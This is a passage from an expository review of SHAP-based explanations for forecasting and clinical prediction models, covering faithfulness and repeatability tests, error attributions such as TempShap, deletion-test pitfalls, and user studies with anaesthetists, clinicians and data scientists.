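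It also helps to compare both models' forecasts with actual sales. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that simple imitations of neural networks could closely match the networks' predictions yet lose their accuracy advantage over simpler models. If AutoGluon forecasts sales noticeably better than its stand-in, the explanation leaves out the reasons for that advantage.

Finally, analysts can train several stand-ins. Caraker and colleagues found that averaging SHAP values over independently trained models made feature rankings much more repeatable. On a breast cancer dataset, their stability score rose from 0.38 to 0.93. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing different types of stand-in as well. If the explanations disagree, the auditor knows not to rely on any one of them. Even if they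 agree, the stand-ins could all differ from AutoGluon, especially if they use the same features.

### When the series itself is hard to forecast

Zhao and Ma also calculate how forecastable each series is. Their measure, spectral predictability, treats a series as a sum of waves of different lengths. Sales with a strong weekly rhythm have most of their power in a few waves, while random noise spreads it over all of them. *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator* (2025) defines the score as

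$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

where *K* is the number of waves and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the power in wave *k*. With four waves, the score is 1 if one wave has all the power, 0.5 if two share it equally and 0 if all four do.

Real noise scores above zero, because in a limited sample some waves are stronger by chance. Zhao and Ma therefore compare each series with pure noise of the same length, and flag it if its score is close to or below the noise's score. By this standard, 66 of the 70 department series were forecastable, but only 496 of the 3,049 individual product series were. The good agreement between AutoGluon and its stand-in may therefore not extend to individual products, which planners often have to order.

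For series with low scores, both models were less accurate and their forecasts were less similar. For a household goods department in California, the forecasts from AutoGluon and the stand-in both followed actual sales closely. For a hobby department in Texas, both models missed many peaks and their forecasts differed. A low score therefore gives a planner reason to distrust both the forecast and its explanation. Wang, Klee and Roos (2025), in *Time Series Forecastability Measures*, suggest treating scores below 0.2 as low, with extra caution for series that are short or have many zeros.

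The score describes a whole series, so it cannot identify which of the 28 forecasts is wrong. It also uses only past sales, so a product that sells irregularly except during planned promotions might get a low score even though a model given the promotion dates could forecast it well. *Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series* (Shu and Lampos, 2026) found that such scores give little warning when conditions change. For weather models trained in one place and used in another, the correlation between the spectral score of the training data and forecast accuracy was −0.10. It rose to 0.53 only when data from the new place was included.

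A high score is also better evidence that the stand-in reproduces AutoGluon's forecasts than that it explains them correctly. In a series with a very regular weekly pattern, the day of the week and last week's sales carry almost the same information. The stand-in can then match AutoGluon closely using either one, even if AutoGluon relies on the other. The series with the best agreement may therefore be the ones where agreement is the weakest evidence of which inputs AutoGluon uses.

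## Benchmark forecasts of weather, equipment and exchange rates: are attributions accurate and repeatable?

Even without a stand-in model, an auditor needs to know whether the attributions describe the forecasting model correctly and whether they would be the same if somebody computed them again. Researchers test both on public datasets, including these:

- **Jena:** hourly measurements of 14 weather variables in the German city of Jena.
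- **ETTh1:** hourly readings of seven variables from an electrical transformer, the device that changes the voltage on a power grid. The usual target is the temperature of its oil.
- **Exchange-Rate:** daily exchange rates of eight currencies.
- **ILI:** records of patients with influenza-like illness.

### What counts as one player

The Shapley formula divides credit among players, which are the units that the software removes and restores. A model that reads the 14 Jena variables over the past 24 hours allows several choices:

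| One player is | Players | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| six hours of all variables | 4 | 16 |
| one variable over all 24 hours | 14 | 16,384 |
| one hour of all variables | 24 | about 17 million |
| one variable at one hour (a cell) | 336 | a number with 102 digits |

Using larger players reduces computation but makes the explanation less detailed. With one player per variable, an explanation might show that air pressure mattered, but not whether the model used this morning's reading or last night's. An explanation with one player per time window shows which period mattered but not which variable.

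WindowSHAP groups neighbouring time steps into windows. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for detecting faults in industrial equipment, can instead treat each sensor or actuator as one player. With 44 sensors and actuators, the calculation took almost the same time however long the input window was. Computing a separate SHAP value for every reading and adding them up soon became too slow for real-time use.

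The exact position of the window boundaries may not matter much. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of cutting a series into segments. Segments of equal length usually worked as well as those from more elaborate methods, and the number of segments mattered more than the method. The models classified whole series rather than forecasting them, so the result may not fully apply to forecasting.

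*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to sequences and lets the analyst choose whether the players are variables, events or cells. It replaces absent values with averages from the training data. It also merges old events into one player. To select which events to merge, it splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, calculates each part's attribution from only four subsets, and moves the split further back until the older part's attribution falls below a threshold.

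TimeSHAP explains individual cells by keeping only the most important variables and events separate. In an illustration with 10 variables and 60 events, it merges the oldest 53 events and singles out three variables and two events, which leaves 13 players instead of 600.

Bento and colleagues developed the method for a model that detects bank fraud. In the cases the model flagged, they could merge about 90% of the sequence because old events had little influence. This may work less well for electricity load, where the value from a week earlier is often informative. The threshold also applies to the combined attribution of the old events, so two large opposing effects could cancel out and not appear in the explanation.

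In the fraud study's audit, TimeSHAP gave the client's age a high attribution, which suggested possible discrimination. A separate check found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. The attribution helped the researchers decide what to check, but they needed the error rates to confirm the problem.

### TempShap: attributing the error

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, treat every cell as a player and divide up the forecast's error instead of the forecast. For a set *S* of known cells, the payoff is

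$$v(S) = -(y - \hat{y}_S)^2$$

where *y* is the actual outcome and *ŷ<sub>S</sub>* is the forecast when the software replaces every cell outside *S* with that variable's training average. A positive attribution means that a cell reduced the squared error, and a negative one means that it increased it. Like the error attributions that Lundberg and colleagues calculated for hospital procedures, these require the actual outcome.

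An input can strongly influence a forecast and still make it worse. Suppose a model predicts 10°C when both of its inputs are absent. Air pressure raises the forecast by 6 degrees and humidity lowers it by 2, so the forecast is 14°C. The actual temperature turns out to be 11°C. The squared error is 1 with neither input, 25 with pressure alone, 9 with humidity alone and 9 with both. The changes in the payoff are:

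| Order | Credit to pressure | Credit to humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure first, then humidity | −24 | +16 |
| Humidity first, then pressure | 0 | −8 |
| Average | −12 | +4 |

Ordinary SHAP gives +6 to pressure and −2 to humidity, which correctly shows that pressure had the larger influence. The error attributions show that this influence made the forecast less accurate. If the actual temperature had been 15°C, the SHAP values would be the same, but the error attributions would be +36 for pressure and −12 for humidity.

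In a model that adds up its inputs, each error attribution is the input's SHAP value times a multiplier that is the same for every input. To get the multiplier, subtract the midpoint between the base value and the forecast from the outcome, then double the result. In the example, the midpoint is 12°C and the outcome is 11°C, so the multiplier is −2. For a single forecast, the error attributions therefore add only whether each input pushed the forecast in a helpful direction. They are more informative over many forecasts, where they can show that an input repeatedly makes the forecast worse.

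TempShap calculates a separate error attribution for each input cell at each forecast step. With 24 hours of Jena data and a 24-hour temperature forecast, it produces 8,064 attributions (336 input cells × 24 forecast steps). Zhao and colleagues summarise these in two profiles. One shows when each variable matters in the input window, and the other shows how much it matters at each forecast step. Both profiles average absolute values, so they don't show whether an input helped or harmed the forecast.

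### What TempShap finds in planted and real data

Zhao and colleagues first tested TempShap on artificial data with planted effects. One variable mattered only around step 9 of a 24-step window and another only around step 17, counting from the oldest step. TempShap's profiles were centred on steps 9.4 and 16.4. PAX-TS, which changes small parts of the input without using Shapley values, gave 9.4 and 15.2. Methods that treat each variable or each time window as a single player cannot recover this pattern.

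As with SHAPformer's artificial data, this tests the model and the explanation together. A second check tests the explanation alone by using linear models, whose correct attributions follow from their weights. TempShap's sampling method recovered these attributions exactly on all three real datasets. This confirms the calculation, although the method is least needed for linear models.

The real datasets gave less distinct patterns. When Zhao and colleagues explained three types of model on Jena, ETTh1 and Exchange-Rate, most profiles were nearly flat across the 24 input steps, and no type consistently relied on more recent data than the others. A profile's centre alone doesn't show whether the profile is flat, because one with peaks at both ends of the window can have the same centre.

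In the Jena forecasts, the two neural networks relied most on potential temperature (air temperature adjusted for pressure), while the linear model relied most on air density. These variables are physically related, so the models could be drawing much the same information from different measurements. For the networks, the ranking of variables kept changing until hour 16 or 17 of the forecast, so an explanation of the first few hours would be a poor guide to the whole day.

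The choice of player can change how much credit variables receive, as well as how detailed the attributions are. In another artificial dataset, two variables were noisy copies of the same signal. Zhao and colleagues measured how much worse the forecasts became without both copies and compared this with the credit each method gave the pair. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing one variable at a time gave the pair only 50% of the correct total, because the model could still use the other copy. TempShap gave the pair 104%. Exact Shapley values that treated each variable's entire history as one player gave it 347%, which is possible because the Shapley axioms fix only the total credit across all players. The researchers suggest that removing a whole history creates very unrealistic inputs.

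### Importance on new data

Economists Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) introduced a similar way to attribute errors, the performance-based Shapley value. It divides a forecasting model's out-of-sample loss (its error on periods not used in training) among its predictors. The values add up to the loss, so a predictor that reduces the loss has a negative value, the opposite of TempShap's convention.

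In forecasts of US inflation, Borup and colleagues found important differences between the predictors that influenced the models most in training and those that contributed most to accuracy afterwards. Their simulations suggest that the model may have learned noise, the relationship between a predictor and inflation may have changed, or the predictor may have become more or less volatile. An auditor could start by examining predictors that have high SHAP rankings but made recent forecasts less accurate.

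Ordinary SHAP values also depend on the data the analyst uses to compute them. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), another study of inflation, most applications in macroeconomic forecasting explain a single model on its training data. An input can then look important because the model memorised accidental patterns. The study instead retrains the model as new data arrive and explains each new forecast. This shows which inputs the model uses on new data, but only an error attribution shows whether they made the forecasts more accurate.

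### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks faithfulness by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and running the model again. If the explanation is right, removing these inputs should change the forecast more than removing others. Some tests measure how far the forecast moves, while others measure how much its error grows.

Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, made an early comparison using electricity consumption and drugstore sales. They replaced top-ranked inputs with random values from the data and recorded how many they had to replace before the forecast moved by 10%. SHAP did best overall, especially on tree models. For changes in one direction in the tree model's sales forecasts, the SHAP ranking required replacing 15% of the inputs, compared with 23% for a simple method that removed one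 input at a time and 61% for a random ranking. But for a neural network trained on the electricity data, the simple method did slightly better than SHAP, at 13% against 14%.

More recently, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, tested explanations of MOMENT, a foundation model for time series. They replaced the highest-ranked lags with the dataset average. A forecast step passed if its value changed by a minimum percentage and by clearly more than after replacing random or low-ranked lags. The table shows the percentage of steps that passed:

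| Dataset | Random ranking | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 13.9 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange-Rate | 17.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| ILI | 17.0 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Integrated gradients moves the inputs gradually from a reference value to their real values and adds up the model's responses along the way. Li and colleagues propose a method called semantic flow.

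TimeSHAP did much better than a random ranking on all four datasets, but neither it nor integrated gradients was consistently better. The pass rate can exaggerate differences between methods. On Weather, TimeSHAP's pass rate was 16 points higher than that of integrated gradients, yet the two were almost equal (0.071 and 0.067) on a second score, which tracks how the forecast changes as more lags are removed. A low pass rate doesn't always mean that an explanation is wrong. If a model relies evenly on many lags, replacing a few may not change the forecast enough to pass.

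Semantic flow might do well on this test without identifying anything specific to the model. It scores each lag by adding up how much the model's internal representation changed from that lag to the present, giving older changes less weight. The published formula adds only positive amounts or zero, so the scores never fall as the lags get older, and the order of the lags is the same for every series, model and forecast step. Read literally, the formula ranks the oldest lag first, but the map that Li and colleagues show for Weather concentrates on recent lags. If their software ranks lags by recency, the test replaces the latest stretch of data, and a fixed rule could pass 96% of steps.

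### How the replacement value affects the result

Deletion tests have the same problem as SHAP, because they also need a value for each missing input. Suppose three consecutive hourly temperature readings are 20°C and the yearly average is 10°C. Replacing the middle reading with the average gives 20, 10 and 20, a sudden drop that may not occur in the model's training data. Given the other two readings, a likely value would be about 20, which would barely change the forecast.

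A method has an advantage if it fills in absent inputs the same way the test does, because it has already measured how the model responds to those values. This was true of the loan test by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, and it also favours TimeSHAP in the test by Li and colleagues, where TimeSHAP and the test both fill in averages.

Zhao and colleagues show how much the replacement can matter. They ranked cells on one set of forecasts and tested the rankings on another, using three datasets, three types of model and three training runs, which makes 27 cases. They compared TempShap with PAX-TS and with leave-one-out, which removes one cell at a time. The table shows how often deleting cells in TempShap's order scored better:

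| Value used for deleted cells | TempShap beats PAX-TS | TempShap beats leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 24 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Likely value given the other cells | 3 of 27 | 11 of 27 |

The rankings and the models were the same in both rows. Only the replacement changed, and it reversed the result.

A shared replacement cannot fully explain TempShap's success in the first test, because leave-one-out also replaced cells with averages and lost. Part of TempShap's success came from the signs of its attributions. Its ranking puts the most helpful cells first, so the test removes those and leaves the harmful ones, which worsen the forecast. When Zhao and colleagues ignored the signs, TempShap beat PAX-TS in only 14 of 27 cases under the first test, but it had the best typical score of all the methods under the second. They do not explain the reversal. Realistic replacements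 may restore much of the information in the deleted cells, so that removing the most helpful ones does less damage.

Which test is more relevant depends on the audit. Replacing a value with the average simulates a sensor stuck at a typical reading. Replacing it with a likely value shows whether the model needs information that the other inputs do not contain. Auditors comparing published deletion scores should check which replacement each study used before treating a higher score as evidence of a better explanation.

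### Why explanations change when repeated

An explanation can change for several reasons, and each needs its own test.

**Sampled orderings.** TempShap restores the cells in a random order, then in the reverse order, and averages the results. For a cell *c*, the variance of the estimate after *m* such pairs is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\phi}_c) = \frac{1}{2m}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(D) + \operatorname{Cov}(D, D')\bigr]$$

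Here *D* is the change in the payoff when the software restores the cell in the random order, and *D′* is the change in the reverse order. With 2*m* independent orders, the covariance term would be zero, so pairing helps when the covariance is negative, that is, when a large change in one order tends to come with a small change in the reverse.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with three players who receive a payoff of 1 only if all of them are present. The last player to join gets the full credit, so each player's Shapley value is 1/3. Averaging a player's credit over one order and its reverse gives 1/2 if the player is first or last, and 0 if the player is in the middle. This average has a variance of 1/18, compared with 1/9 for two independent orders.

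For linear models, a single pair gives the exact error attributions. For other models, the benefit varies. For a neural network on Jena, the relative error was 22% with one pair, compared with 60% with two independent orders, and it fell to 4% with 32 pairs. But for a Transformer on Exchange-Rate, pairing barely helped, and the error was still 36% after 32 pairs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many. The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds and see whether the important attributions change.

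Zhao and colleagues also replaced the training averages used as background data with either random values from the data or values likely given the known cells. The centre of the input profile moved by at most 1.4 steps in every case but one, where it moved by 3. This is only modest evidence of stability, because the centre of a nearly flat profile would not move far anyway.

Papadeas and colleagues compared a background of zeros with one of averages and found little difference for most combinations of data and model. In one exception, the background of averages scored worse even though the test also used averages as replacements, so matching the two does not always help.

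Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, suggest a method for forecasting models that replaces an absent lag with the model's own one-step forecast. This keeps the series more realistic than using an average, but a model that forecasts badly will also produce bad replacements. They tested the method on a simulated series in which each value depends directly on the values one and three steps earlier, but not directly on the value two steps earlier. Their error-based Shapley values correctly singled out lags 1 and 3 for both a classical statistical model and a neural network.

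Fixing the background data and using many orderings makes the explanation of one trained model repeatable, but retraining may change how the model uses its inputs, as happened with SHAPformer and with the boosted trees of Caraker and colleagues. TempShap's published profiles come from single training runs, so some of the differences between model types on Jena could be due to chance. Retraining each model several times would show how much of the difference remains.

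Changing a temperature reading by much less than the sensor's margin of error should not normally produce a very different explanation. A test of this needs to record the forecast as well as the attributions. If the forecast jumps, a faithful explanation should also change, and the problem lies in the model. If the forecast stays the same but the attributions change greatly, the explanation is too fragile to rely on.

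Li and colleagues measured how much small input changes affect MOMENT's internal representation. The representation was about 20 times more sensitive on ETTh1 than on Exchange-Rate, yet TimeSHAP had its highest pass rate on ETTh1. Measuring the representation's stability therefore can't replace testing the attributions directly.

### Comparing SHAP with other explanations of electricity demand

In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) propose measures of both faithfulness and repeatability. They estimated the yearly electricity use per square metre of 1,262 Irish households from 14 characteristics, such as floor area and number of residents. The measures could also apply to forecasts from past values, which this study did not make.

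The comparison covered four methods. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, explained the same XGBoost model. LIME randomly varies the inputs around one prediction and fits a simple linear model to the results. The other two methods are models that need no separate explanation. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns one curve for each feature and adds up their values, and linear regression gives each feature a fixed weight.

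| Measure | SHAP | LIME | EBM | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 100% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 14.3% |
| Stability | 0.697 | 0.634 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| Change after replacing the top positive feature | −7.3 | −6.9 | −7.9 | −5.3 |
| Change after replacing the top negative feature | +6.4 | +5.5 | +5.1 | +6.2 |

To measure consistency, Haag and colleagues divided the households into five groups with similar electricity use and tested whether each feature's attributions varied by similar amounts in every group. The score is the percentage of features that showed no significant difference. An accurate explanation can still score low. The attributions of a linear regression follow directly from its weights, so they describe the model exactly, but they scored 14.3%.

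To measure stability, the researchers grouped similar households and found the most important feature in each group. A score of 1 means that every group had the same most important feature. This measures agreement between groups of different households, whereas stability usually means that similar households receive similar explanations. If floor area matters most in large houses and electric heating matters most in small flats, a correct explanation would score lower for showing this difference.

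The last two rows are deletion tests, in kilowatt-hours per square metre. Deleting the features selected by SHAP changed the predictions more, in both directions, than deleting those selected by LIME, which is reasonable evidence that SHAP identified more influential features in the XGBoost model. The comparison with EBM and linear regression is less meaningful because they are different models, and a model that responds strongly to its inputs will show larger changes even if every explanation is exact.

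When Haag and colleagues combined these measures with predictive accuracy, SHAP ranked first and EBM second. But an EBM's main advantage is that its curves are the model, so an auditor doesn't need to check whether a separate explanation is faithful. In this study, the EBM explained 61% of the variation in electricity use, compared with 67% for XGBoost and 54% for linear regression. Where the loss of accuracy relative to XGBoost is acceptable, choosing the simpler EBM avoids several of the problems that deletion tests try to measure.

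## Anaesthetists predicting low blood oxygen with SHAP explanations

An explanation can be faithful and repeatable without helping its reader. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the judgements people make with and without it. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues did this with doctors and a model called Prescience. A journal version followed in 2018.

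Prescience forecasts hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood that can damage the heart and brain. Hypoxaemia here means an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower. Anaesthetists already monitor blood oxygen with a sensor, but the sensor shows a fall only once it has begun. Prescience predicts the risk for the whole operation before surgery starts, and then the risk for the next five minutes during surgery.

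### How the display reduces thousands of features to a few

The researchers built Prescience from boosted decision trees, using records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The version that runs during surgery uses 3,905 features, including the patient's age and weight, words from medical notes, drug doses and signals from the monitors. Each signal supplies several features. For oxygen saturation, these include three running averages that count recent readings more heavily, with half-lives of six seconds, one minute and five minutes.

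Anaesthetists can't read 3,905 attributions in an operating theatre, so the software treats all the features from one signal as a single player and labels only the groups with the largest effects. It uses the marginal rule, with 20 representative records as background data, and produces an explanation in less than five seconds.

In one example, the screen shows that the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the normal odds, and breaks this number down:

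| Factor | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| Normal pulse | 0.75 |
| Low tidal volume (the gas exhaled per breath) | 1.4 |
| High body mass index | 1.9 |
| All other factors | 1.2 |
| Together | 2.4 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The factors multiply because the software calculates SHAP values for the logarithm of the odds. The SHAP values of −0.29, +0.34, +0.64 and +0.18 add up to 0.87, so together they multiply the odds by *e*<sup>0.87</sup>, or about 2.4. If the normal chance is 1%, the patient's chance is about 2.4%.

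An anaesthetist cannot change a patient's body mass index during an operation but can often correct a low tidal volume. In a recorded case that Lundberg and colleagues describe, the predicted risk jumped mainly because the tidal volume had dropped, and the patient's oxygen then fell. A doctor who saw that explanation in time would have known to check the tidal volume first.

SHAP explanations are not treatment recommendations, because a feature that raises the predicted risk does not necessarily cause low blood oxygen. For example, the model predicts a higher risk when the concentration of inhaled oxygen is very high, perhaps because doctors give more oxygen to patients who are already in danger. A low predicted risk can also mislead, because it may be low due to the treatment that such patients usually receive.

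The researchers also compared the model's most important features with lists from four anaesthetists. The two broadly agreed, but the anaesthetists ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth among the risks to consider before surgery, and neither was important in the model. The hospital records captured both conditions poorly. This finding is useful for an audit because the model's estimate probably doesn't fully account for a patient's severe asthma, which gives the anaesthetist a good reason to raise it.

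### The experiment

Five practising anaesthetists looked at recorded data from operations not used to train Prescience. In 198 tasks set before surgery and 523 set during it, they estimated how many times higher or lower than normal the risk of hypoxaemia was. The researchers split the tasks into two sets. Three doctors had Prescience's help on the first set only, and the other two on the second set only, so no doctor saw the same task both with and without help.

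The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia received a higher risk estimate than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery, next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

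The improvement with help is large and very unlikely to be due to the choice of cases. How far it applies to other anaesthetists is less certain, because only five took part and the significance test resampled the cases, not the doctors. The doctors also worked only from recorded data, and seeing the patient in a real operation might improve their unaided estimates.

### What the explanation added

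The doctors who had help saw the model's risk estimate and its explanation together, so the estimate alone could account for their whole improvement. When predicting before surgery, these doctors achieved an AUC of 0.76. A doctor who ignored the explanations and copied the estimates would have matched the model's AUC of 0.83.

Separating the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction requires another group of doctors who see only the prediction. If that group had scored 0.70 before surgery, the explanation would have added 0.06. If it had scored 0.76, the explanation would have added nothing, and if it had scored 0.80, the explanation would have made the doctors' predictions worse. The published results are compatible with all three. Some studies of fraud analysts include a prediction-only group, but later medical studies have often left it out. For example, *Enhancing decision-making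 in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* (2025) had a rater assess ten brain-tumour cases with both the model's predictions and their SHAP explanations, and compared the results with those of a human expert and the model working separately.

The experiment also gives no evidence that explanations help doctors catch the model's mistakes. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. They infer this from the doctors' lower AUC, but a few large mistakes could lower the AUC even if most of the doctors' changes were improvements. A better test would select the cases in which Prescience was wrong and compare how often doctors corrected it with and without the explanation.

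The doctors estimated risks but did not choose treatments, so the experiment could not have detected whether an explanation helps a doctor respond faster or more appropriately. An explanation might do so even if it does not improve the estimate.

### From 15% to 30%

Lundberg and colleagues estimate that anaesthetists who now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events could anticipate 30% with Prescience, or about 2.4 million more each year in the United States. They assume the 15% figure and extrapolate from results on recorded cases to 30 million operations a year.

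False alarms would probably be a much bigger problem in practice than in the experiment. About a third of the moments during surgery that the doctors judged came just before an episode of hypoxaemia, and the researchers left out ambiguous cases. Suppose an alarm catches 30% of events and goes off wrongly at 5% of other moments. Over 1,000 such moments, it would give about 100 correct alarms and 33 false ones. If only 2% of moments preceded an event, the AUC would be the same, but there would be 6 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

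The researchers add that many of the extra events may be preventable, because 20% of the model's risk prediction comes from drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. But that percentage only describes the model's prediction, so it doesn't show what effect changing a setting would have.

### A trial during live surgery

Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during real operations. Periop ORACLE, a later trial in St. Louis, tested similar help for other complications. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Working remotely, anaesthesia clinicians followed operations and rated each patient's risk of death and kidney injury on a five-point scale. In a random half of the reviews, before rating the risk, they opened a display with the predicted probabilities, the most influential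 features and their Shapley values.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. An agreement score of 1 means that clinician and model always agreed, and 0 means that they agreed no more than by chance.

| Outcome | Agreement with the model, without and with help | AUC, without and with help |
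|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.62 and 0.75 | 0.780 and 0.793 |
| Kidney injury within 7 days | 0.54 and 0.79 | 0.688 and 0.734 |

The display clearly brought the clinicians' predictions closer to the model's, but neither increase in accuracy was statistically significant. A useful effect is still possible, because only 98 patients died and the result for death is compatible with anything from a fall in accuracy of 0.07 to a rise of almost 0.10. On past records, the models had scored about 0.9 for both outcomes, well above the clinicians who used them in the trial.

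ORACLE has no prediction-only group either. Fritz and colleagues compared the display with no machine-learning help because that is closer to current practice. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether a hospital should install the whole system, but it cannot show whether the Shapley values are worth including.

In August 2026, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed the field in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. SHAP had become the dominant explanation method, but they still found no prospective trial comparing surgical patients' outcomes between AI with an explanation and AI alone. They propose a trial with three groups: standard assessment, prediction alone, and prediction with an explanation. The trial could also record what doctors do, such as how often they change the dose of the anaesthetic propofol for patients at high risk of low blood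 pressure.

They argue that explanations are useful because a 78% risk of low blood pressure gives a doctor nothing to act on, whereas a large attribution for the propofol dose suggests that the dose may need reconsidering. They also point out that doctors sometimes use tools that don't explain their results. Many anaesthetists rely on the Bispectral Index, a number that estimates the depth of anaesthesia from brain activity. Its manufacturer keeps the calculation secret, but doctors came to trust the index through clinical trials.

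### Prediction alone, then with an explanation

A study of insulin dosing separates the effect of a model's recommendation from the effect of its explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose doses for 40 hospital patients, first without AI, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with both the dose and an explanation. The explanation used a variant of the Shapley value that also gives credit to pairs of features. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

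| Measure | No AI | Dose alone | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The full system improved accuracy significantly compared with no AI, mainly among less experienced clinicians. Adding the explanation to the dose improved accuracy further, but not significantly. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because every clinician judged the same cases under each condition in the same order, with at least a week between rounds. Confidence rose about as much when the explanation appeared as when the dose did. This rise is useful only if it is larger for good doses than for bad ones, which can't be determined from an average.

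He and colleagues had also adjusted the explanations to fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen after their lunchtime insulin was cut from 6 units to 3. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The researchers added a constraint, and the explanation then showed it raising the dose. However, the constraint did not change the dosing model itself. If the model did respond to the combination in the wrong direction, the corrected explanation hid a fault. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%, but these ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed to specialists, not how accurately they described the model.

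In a further test with ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended doses but secretly scrambled the explanations. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors, which suggests that the clinicians did read the explanations. The harm from scrambling is harder to measure, because the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, and a doctor who loses confidence after reading a nonsensical explanation is reacting sensibly.

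Studies with other kinds of explanation have produced mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But in an August 2026 study of diagnosis from images, clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. People also relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own view. Neither study used SHAP, so we can't tell from them whether SHAP helps.

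### Trust and acceptance

Clinicians often like SHAP. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports written by a language model increased their trust in a system that detects irregular heartbeats. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) found strong support for SHAP among staff who treat heart disease, many of whom said that the explanations matched their clinical experience. One staff member did not know what a SHAP value was until the researchers explained it, and others wanted the plots to show the normal range of each measurement. This feedback is useful for designing displays, but clinicians' approval of SHAP does not show that they can tell right predictions from wrong ones.

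A chart of feature weights does not always raise trust either. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) describes a study by Pálfi and colleagues in which British family doctors used a cancer risk calculator. Adding a chart of each feature's weight, taken from the model's coefficients, did not make the doctors more likely to trust the calculator or follow its advice.

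Clinicians who follow most of a model's predictions may be accepting many wrong ones. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians judged predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. They generally rated SHAP the easiest to understand and act on of three kinds of explanation, and they followed 86% of the predictions on average. In a thesis on the same study, Orlowska reports that only half of the predictions were correct. Out of every 100 predictions, the clinicians would therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so they might have accepted just as many without any explanation.

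## Data scientists searching for planted data faults

Data scientists might get more out of SHAP plots than doctors, who are not trained to read them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this by planting faults in a dataset and watching whether data scientists noticed them.

### Six issues and who found them

The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often faced at work. They then built those problems into a task based on the Adult Income data, a public extract from the 1994 US census. The model in the task predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

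Eleven data scientists explored the data and a trained model in a programming notebook. Five used SHAP to explain a LightGBM model. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which has one curve per feature, like the explainable boosting machine in the Irish household study. Both models were right in about 90% of test cases.

| Issue | What the researchers did | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
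| Missing values | replaced the age of 10% of high earners with 38, the average | 4 |
| Outdated data | asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | gave one type of employer three different names | 1 |
| Redundant features | included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary bins | cut weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
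| Too few cases | asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The two high scores are for issues raised in the questions. Participants could doubt a model trained on 1994 data without looking at a plot. For the four faults hidden in the data, they made 11 of 44 possible discoveries.

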